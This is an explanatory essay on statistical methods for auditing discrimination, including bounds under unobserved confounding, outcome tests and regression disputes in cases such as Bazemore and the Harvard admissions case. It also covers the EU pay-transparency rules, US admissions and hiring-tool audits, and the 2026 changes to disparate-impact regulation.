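Medical records have the opposite gap from bail records, because nobody can know what would have happened to a treated patient without the drug. Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, fill part of this gap with records from before the drug was available.

They ask whether patients who would die without a treatment are equally likely to get it in each racial group. In symbols, they compare

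P(T = 1 | Y(0) = 1)

between groups. T is 1 if the patient gets the treatment, and Y(0) is 1 if the patient would die without it. They call this the treatment rate among the needy. The earlier records show how likely patients with given covariates were to die when nobody could get the drug. The later records show how many similar patients received it.

These two facts alone can limit the possible treatment rate among patients who need treatment. Suppose 90 of 100 patients would die without treatment, and doctors treat 50 of the 100. At most 10 of those 50 would have survived anyway, so between 40 and 50 of them needed treatment. The treatment rate among patients in need is therefore between 40 / 90 = 44% and 50 / 90 = 56%, whatever hidden information the doctors used. Byun and colleagues calculate such limits for each combination of covariates and average them, which narrows the range. Their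 method uses recorded covariates without assuming that the list is complete.

The study applied the method to Paxlovid, an antiviral drug for COVID-19, using records from 76 American data centres. The data were not useful without a further assumption, because few of the patients would have died without treatment. If 10 of 1,000 patients would die untreated and doctors treat 100, those 100 could include all 10 or none of them.

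Byun and colleagues therefore added a limit, γ, on the influence of hidden information about who would die:

1/γ ≤ P(T = 1 | Y(0) = 0, X) / P(T = 1 | Y(0) = 1, X) ≤ γ

If γ is 1, among patients with the same covariates, those who would die are just as likely to get the drug as those who would survive. If γ is 1.1, one group may be up to 10% more likely to get it than the other.

Let π be the treatment rate among patients with certain covariates and μ their risk of death without treatment. The treatment rate among the needy then lies between

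π / [μ + γ(1 − μ)] and π / [μ + (1 − μ)/γ]

When death is rare, these limits are close to π/γ and π × γ. Suppose doctors treat 10% of White patients and 8% of Black patients. If γ is 1.11, the treatment rates among patients in need are between 9.0% and 11.1% for White patients and between 7.2% and 8.9% for Black patients. The ranges don't overlap, so White patients in need must have been more likely to get the drug. If γ is 1.12, the ranges just overlap, and the auditor can't tell whether White patients in need were more likely to get it.

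In the real data, needy Black patients were less likely to get Paxlovid than needy White patients for any γ up to 1.11, and less likely than needy Asian patients for any γ up to 1.21. For comparison, Byun and colleagues calculated how strongly diabetes, a known risk factor for severe COVID-19, was linked to treatment, and got a corresponding value of 1.09. They conclude that an unrecorded factor would have to matter more than diabetes to explain the disparities.

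The margin between 1.09 and 1.11 is slim, and doctors could easily learn more about a patient's risk from an examination than from a record of diabetes. But the ranges overlap only if hidden information leads doctors to favour the sickest patients in the Black group and the less sick in the White group. If doctors favoured sicker patients equally strongly in both groups, the ratio between the groups' rates would stay about the same when death is rare, so a hidden factor has to affect treatment differently by race to explain the gap.

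The method assumes that patients with the same covariates would have had the same risk of death in both periods without the drug. This is doubtful for COVID-19, since Paxlovid arrived in the United States in December 2021, when the Omicron variant was replacing an earlier one. The method also assumes that the recorded characteristics of patients in need stayed the same within each racial group. If it finds that Black patients received the drug less often, it can't show whether doctors didn't offer it, the patients were tested too late or more of them declined it.

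### Outcomes of the people selected

In 1993, the economist Gary Becker proposed a test that needs neither covariates nor an experiment. If a lender holds minority applicants to a higher standard, the minority applicants it approves should be unusually safe borrowers. An auditor can therefore compare repayment rates among approved borrowers from each group, and a higher rate among minority borrowers suggests a double standard.

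This comparison, called an outcome test, uses records that lenders already have, and the auditor doesn't need to know what the loan officer saw. But it can easily give the wrong answer. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a lender that approves everyone with at least a 90% chance of repaying. White applicants have either a 95% or a 50% chance, and Black applicants have either a 99% or a 50% chance. White borrowers will repay 95% of the time and Black borrowers 99%, so the test suggests discrimination even though the lender applies the same rule to everyone.

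An outcome test can also make the opposite error and miss a real double standard. In the example from the debate over the Boston study, a lender set a stricter risk limit for minority applicants but still saw more defaults among them, because most of its White borrowers were far safer than the limit required.

Both errors occur because the double standard affects marginal applicants, the ones who only just pass, while the repayment rate is an average over everyone who passes. Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality. Jung and colleagues cite a study of police searches in North Carolina in which it probably made an outcome test misleading. That study introduced a "threshold test", which estimates each group's distribution of risk and the standard that officers apply to that group. The result depends on the assumed shape of the model as well as on the data.

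Comparing randomly assigned judges is a better way to find the marginal cases. Suppose a strict judge releases 70 of 100 White defendants, and 20 of those released commit misconduct. A lenient judge releases 80 of 100 similar White defendants, and 25 of those released do. If the lenient judge would release everyone the strict judge would, the 10 additional defendants account for 5 more cases of misconduct, so the marginal White defendants have a risk of 50%. If the same increase in releases adds only 4 cases among Black defendants, their marginal risk is 40%, and the judges are accepting more risk from White defendants. Arnold and Dobbie, with Crystal Yang, used this kind of comparison in an earlier bail study, published in 2018.

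Even this version can miss discrimination by a judge who predicts risk accurately. Suppose Black defendants have a higher average risk, and a judge detains anyone whose estimated risk is above 40%, whatever their race. Because of the difference in averages, the judge estimates a risk of 42% for a Black defendant and 38% for a White defendant with the same file, and detains only the Black defendant. If these estimates are right on average, marginal defendants of both races have a risk of 40%, so the test detects no discrimination.

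Economists call this statistical discrimination. American law forbids bail judges to discriminate by race even when race helps predict misconduct. In their later study, Arnold and colleagues found evidence of both statistical discrimination and racial bias at the margin in New York, so an outcome test would have missed part of the disparate impact they measured.

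## What do courts and regulators make of an unexplained gap?

Unlike a researcher, a court has to rule for one side even when the cause of a residual gap is unknown. The law therefore requires one side to explain the gap, and that side loses if it can't. An employer or lender with that duty may be blamed for a gap that came from a difference nobody recorded. Courts and regulators also have to decide which explanations to accept. If they accept a factor that discrimination has already shaped, such as a prejudiced manager's ratings, they may clear a decision-maker who caused the gap.

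### Regressions that leave something out

Black employees of the North Carolina Agricultural Extension Service, a public agency that advises farmers, sued over their pay, and the US government took their side. The government's expert used a regression to compare employees with the same education, length of service and job title, and estimated that Black employees earned $331 less than White employees in 1974. The lower courts rejected this evidence, partly because the regression left out other influences on pay, such as differences between counties.

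The US Supreme Court held in *United States v. Friday* (1986) that leaving out a variable normally makes a regression less convincing but doesn't prevent a court from considering it. Lawyers usually cite the case under the name of its companion, *Bazemore v. Friday*. The employees alleging pay discrimination had to show that it was more likely than not, which they could do without measuring everything that affects pay. The Court warned in a footnote that some regressions may be too incomplete to be relevant at all. Most courts largely ignored that warning, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Supreme Court Again Strikes Down a Regression Model*.

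In *Sobel v. Yeshiva Univ.* (1988), a federal appeals court in New York said that an employer who challenges a regression for omitting a factor has to show that including the factor would weaken the finding, not just name the factor.

Suppose a regression finds that Black employees earn $2,000 less than similar White employees, and the employer objects that the regression omits professional certificates. The omitted-variable formula implies that the employer has to show both that certificates raise pay and that White employees are more likely to hold them. If a certificate adds $4,000 to pay and is 30 percentage points more common among the White employees, it explains 0.3 × $4,000 = $1,200 of the gap and leaves $800 unexplained.

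This is a sensible rule when the employer has the personnel records, because the employer can do the calculation more easily than its employees can. It works less well for factors that nobody recorded, such as how well people handled difficult clients. An employer who paid for that skill may be unable to prove it, and so may get the blame for an unrecorded difference in skill.

The regression in *Bazemore* could also have understated the discrimination. If the agency was slower to promote Black employees, then job title is a mediator, and controlling for it removes part of the discrimination from the estimate.

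### The personal rating at Harvard

Students for Fair Admissions (SFFA), a group that opposes racial preferences, sued Harvard in 2014, claiming among other things that it penalised Asian American applicants relative to White applicants. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts (2019) heard from two economists, Peter Arcidiacono for SFFA and David Card for Harvard, who had analysed the same six years of records, covering about 150,000 applicants, and reached opposite conclusions.

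Much of the dispute was about one covariate, the personal rating, which was meant to reflect qualities such as leadership, self-confidence and grit. Harvard's admissions officers gave each applicant this rating along with academic, extracurricular and athletic ratings, with 1 as the best score. Excluding recruited athletes, over 60% of Asian American applicants got a 1 or 2 for academics, compared with 46% of White applicants. For the personal rating, the figures were 18% and 22.6%.

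Both economists used logistic regression, and both controlled for grades, test scores, family background and many other things. Their preferred models differed in these ways:

| | Arcidiacono (for SFFA) | Card (for Harvard) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal rating | Left out | Included |
| Recruited athletes, children of alumni or staff, and applicants on a special list kept by the admissions office | Left out | Included |
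| Parents' occupation, intended career, and whether a staff member interviewed the applicant | Left out | Included |
| Effect of race allowed to vary with economic disadvantage | Yes | No |
| Admissions years | Pooled | Modelled separately |
| Estimated effect of being Asian American | Negative and statistically significant | Slightly negative overall, not significant, and positive in three of the six years |

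Arcidiacono argued that race affected the personal rating itself, so controlling for the rating would hide part of the penalty. In the top tenth of applicants by grades and test scores, 22.2% of Asian Americans got a high personal rating, compared with 29.6% of White applicants. Arcidiacono also modelled the rating with nearly all the available covariates, and the model implied that the average Asian American applicant's chance of a high rating would have been 21.6% without any effect of race, rather than 17.8%. Alumni interviewers, who also gave personal ratings, gave high ones to Asian American and White applicants about equally often.

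Card replied that the rating contains information from essays and recommendation letters that no other variable captures, so leaving it out causes omitted-variable bias. Among applicants with an academic rating of 2, about 43% of White applicants had very strong recommendations, compared with about 37% of Asian Americans. Harvard had scored the letters, and both models could include those scores, but a single score leaves out much of what a teacher writes.

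Both arguments can be right at once. Suppose that essays and letters account for 3 points of the 3.8-point gap between 17.8% and 21.6%, and prejudice among admissions officers for the other 0.8. If the model includes the rating, all 3.8 points are treated as legitimate, and if it omits the rating, all 3.8 are counted against Harvard. Neither version can isolate the 0.8, because the data contain only the final rating.

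The court considered both models defensible. It adopted most of Card's choices, let the effect of race vary with disadvantage as Arcidiacono had, and looked at the results with and without the personal rating. In both versions, the estimated effect of being Asian American was negative and well below one percentage point in size. It was statistically significant only when the rating was left out.

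An effect of that size matters more because Harvard admitted such a small share of its applicants. A penalty that lowered a group's admission rate by half a percentage point, from 6% to 5.5%, would exclude one in twelve of the applicants who would otherwise have been admitted.

The court ruled for Harvard but found that the disparity in personal ratings had "not been fully and satisfactorily explained". It thought that most of the disparity probably came from recommendations, earlier achievements or real differences in personal qualities, and that unconscious bias might have had a slight effect. It also gave weight to admissions officers' testimony that they hadn't used race in the personal rating or seen any improper discrimination. That testimony is decent evidence against deliberate discrimination but weak evidence against unconscious bias, which the officers wouldn't have noticed.

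The other ratings show how hard it is to interpret a residual gap. Asian American applicants got higher academic and extracurricular ratings than Arcidiacono's models predicted. Arcidiacono thought unrecorded strengths probably explained these higher ratings, but he blamed bias for the lower personal ratings. The court pointed out that unrecorded factors and slight bias could each have contributed to both patterns.

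In *Students for Fair Admissions v. President & Fellows of Harvard* (2020), a federal appeals court upheld the ruling for Harvard. The College Fix's *Harvard admissions is not biased against Asian Americans, appeals court rules* quotes the court's distinction between race "being correlated with the personal rating" and race influencing it. The distinction is correct, but the regressions couldn't establish which had happened. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against Harvard for openly using race in admissions, without choosing between the two regression models.

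The lower courts accepted the personal rating as a control, so they risked clearing Harvard on the basis of a factor that was itself biased. Relying only on the model without the rating would have risked blaming Harvard for what teachers wrote about applicants.

### Europe's 5% rule

The European Union's Pay Transparency Directive, adopted in 2023, puts more of the burden on the employer. Employers with at least 100 workers must report the gap between women's and men's average pay in each category of workers, meaning people who do the same work or work of equal value. The employer must carry out a joint pay assessment with workers' representatives if three conditions hold:

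- The gap in a category is at least 5%.
- The employer hasn't justified it by objective, gender-neutral criteria.
- The employer hasn't corrected it within six months of reporting it.

The rule resembles an audit that matches only on job category. The employer then has to propose any other covariates, such as experience or night shifts, and justify them.

The 5% trigger includes no test for chance. Suppose an employer ignores sex when setting the pay of 10 women and 10 men in one category, and individual pay typically varies by about 10% from the average for other reasons. Women's and men's average pay will still differ by 5% or more about a quarter of the time. An employer with many small categories should therefore expect some false alarms, and may struggle to explain them if it kept poor records of why it paid people what it did. But the trigger leads to an investigation rather than a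 finding of discrimination, so its sensitivity is easier to defend than it would be in court.

The rule can also clear an employer too easily, because comparing pay within categories may miss unequal promotion. Suppose a company pays men and women the same, €15 an hour in its lower grade and €25 in its higher grade. If 70% of women and 30% of men are in the lower grade, women average €18 and men €22, a gap of 18%, but there is no gap within either grade. The company would still have to report the 18% gap, but only a gap within a category triggers the assessment. The same problem arises if an employer justifies a gap with a prejudiced manager's performance ratings.

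Member states had until 7 June 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovakia did so in time, according to the National Law Review's *EU Pay Transparency* (2026). Deloitte's *EU Pay Transparency Directive Legal Tracker* gives this position on 20 November 2026:

| Status | Member states |
|---|---|
| Full national law in force | Greece, Italy, Lithuania, Malta, Slovakia, Spain |
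| Full law adopted but not yet in force | Finland |
| Only some duties in force, or only for some public employers | Austria, Belgium, Czechia, Estonia, Poland |
| No national law to implement the directive | Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Denmark, France, Germany, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Portugal, Romania, Slovenia, Sweden |

Some of the countries in the last row have older pay-reporting laws, and several have bills in progress. Sweden's government has said it doesn't intend to introduce its drafted law and wants the EU to reopen the directive.

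National versions differ in ways that affect the comparison. In Italy, for example, the categories follow the job levels in collective agreements, which the law presumes to be acceptable. That makes it harder to challenge a grading system that undervalues jobs done mostly by women. In most countries with a full law, the first reports are due in June 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how often gaps will trigger an assessment.

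### Admissions data by race and test score

In August 2025 the US government announced the Admissions and Consumer Transparency Supplement (ACTS), a new collection of admissions data. It covers about 2,200 four-year colleges and asked for seven years of data in its first round, according to NACAC's *ACTS One Pager* (2026). Colleges report applications, admissions, enrolment and financial aid for each combination of race and sex. They also break these figures down by grade and test-score quintile, family income and other characteristics, as AACRAO's *Getting Your ACTS Together* describes. Anyone with the data can therefore compare admission rates for applicants of different races in the same score band.

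Officials want the data to find colleges that still give racial preferences despite the Supreme Court's ruling. *Washington Wants More Race Data From Colleges* (Garcia, 2026) quotes Education Secretary Linda McMahon, who said the government wouldn't let colleges presume that applicants' "skin color matters more than their hard work and accomplishments". On this view, scores and grades measure accomplishment, and a large racial gap among applicants with similar scores suggests a preference.

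The Institute for Higher Education Policy, a research group, argues in *All the ways ED's latest admissions data collection went wrong* (2026) that the Education Department's data can reveal inequities but can't prove whether race decided an admission. It is right about causation, since score bands don't capture essays or recommendations, which mattered a lot in the Harvard case.

The bands are also coarse. Suppose a college ignores race and admits 20% of applicants in the upper half of a band and 10% in the lower half. If 60% of one group's applicants are in the upper half, compared with 40% of another's, the college will admit 16% of the first group and 14% of the second. Part of any gap within a band may therefore come from poor matching. Very large gaps at many score levels would be harder to explain this way, and would be a reasonable ground for examining individual applications.

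Garcia makes a different criticism, that unequal schooling has already shaped the scores. Garcia notes that more than 35% of Indigenous students attend a school that offers no Advanced Placement (AP) courses, which are college-level classes taught in high schools. For Black students the figure is about 16%, hardly above the national average of 15%, so unequal access to schools with AP courses explains little in their case. Garcia's other evidence is stronger. Even in schools with the same AP courses, Black students' enrolment rates are up to 11.6 percentage points below their peers'. In one study, school counsellors who read equivalent transcripts were less likely to recommend Black girls for AP Calculus.

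This gives colleges a reason to consider an applicant's opportunities alongside the score. It doesn't show whether a particular college considered race, so it bears more on what admissions should reward than on whether the government's causal claim is right.

ACTS doesn't itself make a college liable for a gap, but a college under investigation may in practice have to explain one. The main risk is that colleges will be blamed for gaps that reflect differences between applicants that the score bands miss. Comparing applicants with equal scores could also clear a college that gives test scores more weight than they deserve, as with the diploma rule.

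The government has taken the opposite approach to data on workers. Since 1966 companies with at least 100 employees have had to report how many people of each sex and race they employ in each of 10 broad job categories. In July 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, voted 2–1 to propose ending the requirement. The EEOC argues that it doesn't need the data to enforce the law, according to Greene (2026), *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*. The reports don't include workers' qualifications, so they are much weaker evidence about any employer's decisions than the admissions data are about a college's. But without them, the public and researchers would have fewer ways to notice a disparity worth investigating.

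### Hiring tools in New York City

New York City's law on automated hiring tools, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires no covariates at all. The independent auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects and divides it by the share for the group with the highest rate:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

If the tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The employer must publish a summary of the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two.

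At the invented employer from the hiring audit, 38% of White applicants and 22% of Black applicants got an offer. If a tool had made those decisions, the impact ratio would be 22 / 38 = 0.58. It would be 40 / 50 = 0.80 among applicants with degrees and 10 / 20 = 0.50 among those without. The city's audit would include only the overall ratio of 0.58, which reflects both unequal treatment of similar applicants and the groups' different shares of degree holders.

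A tool that ignored race and applied the White applicants' offer rates to everyone would make offers to 50% of people with degrees and 20% of people without. Because fewer of the Black applicants have degrees, 32% of them would get an offer, compared with 38% of the White applicants, and the ratio would be 32 / 38 = 0.84. A reader who took any ratio below 1 as proof of unequal treatment would blame this tool for a difference in degrees that the audit didn't record.

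The city's method doesn't adjust for anything, so it can't clear an employer by adjusting for a tainted factor. It would have exposed the diploma rule, which produced a ratio of 15 / 35 = 0.43. But it can miss discrimination when the disadvantaged group is better qualified. The second invented lender treated minority applicants worse, yet it approved 65% of both groups, which gives a ratio of 1.

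The law sets no minimum ratio for a tool and doesn't require the employer to explain a low one. Anyone who wants an explanation has to seek it under another law. Federal guidelines from 1978 do include a benchmark, the four-fifths rule, under which a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact.

### US disparate-impact rules in late 2026

A raw ratio matters most in law where a rule can be unlawful because of its effects. The Supreme Court accepted that principle for employment in *Griggs*, and Congress later wrote it into Title VII. Once workers show that a requirement disproportionately excludes a group, the employer has to show that the requirement is necessary for the job. This stops an employer from using an unjustified requirement to explain away the gap it causes. It also means that an employer with a useful requirement may be held liable if the evidence for it is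 weak.

Federal agencies have been abandoning this approach since an executive order in April 2025. In credit, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule on 22 April 2026 that removed the "effects test" from its regulations. The rule also states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't recognise disparate-impact liability, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the rule, which took effect on 21 July.

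In January, the federal housing department (HUD, 2026) proposed removing its disparate-impact regulations and leaving the question to the courts. The Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. That law also covers mortgages, so the CFPB's rule doesn't by itself end such claims against mortgage lenders.

Other agencies have changed the rules for organisations that receive federal money. The Justice Department rescinded its disparate-impact provisions in December 2025, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*. The Transportation Department did the same in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026). In July the Education Department stopped treating school policies as discriminatory for disproportionately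 harming one group, unless the discrimination is intentional. Ma (2026), in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, notes that the old standard had mostly been used to challenge school discipline, because Black students are more likely to be suspended or expelled.

Workers can still bring disparate-impact claims because an agency can't repeal the statute that allows them. But in October 2026 the EEOC's proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines went to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

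The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate impact cases in August. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports the agency's argument that liability without intent effectively makes companies take race into account. A company that feared a lawsuit over any raw gap might well do that. The concern is weaker where the law lets a company keep a requirement it can justify, as it does under *Griggs*.

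These changes make a matched audit more decisive for federal regulators. If only intentional discrimination counts, an auditor who matches people on credit scores or diplomas no longer hides anything the regulators would act on. There is less risk of blaming a company for a difference between people that the data don't record, but more risk of clearing one because the auditor matched on a factor that itself reflects discrimination.

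Companies still have reasons to measure disparate impact. Steptoe's *CFPB Finalizes Rule Narrowing Fair Lending Regulations* points out that many state laws still recognise it and that New Jersey recently adopted detailed rules. A disparity can also support a claim of intentional discrimination, as Mondaq's *DOJ Eliminates Disparate Impact Liability Under Title VI* notes. For example, if a company keeps a requirement after learning that it excludes many Black applicants and doesn't predict performance, a court may suspect that the company intended to exclude them.
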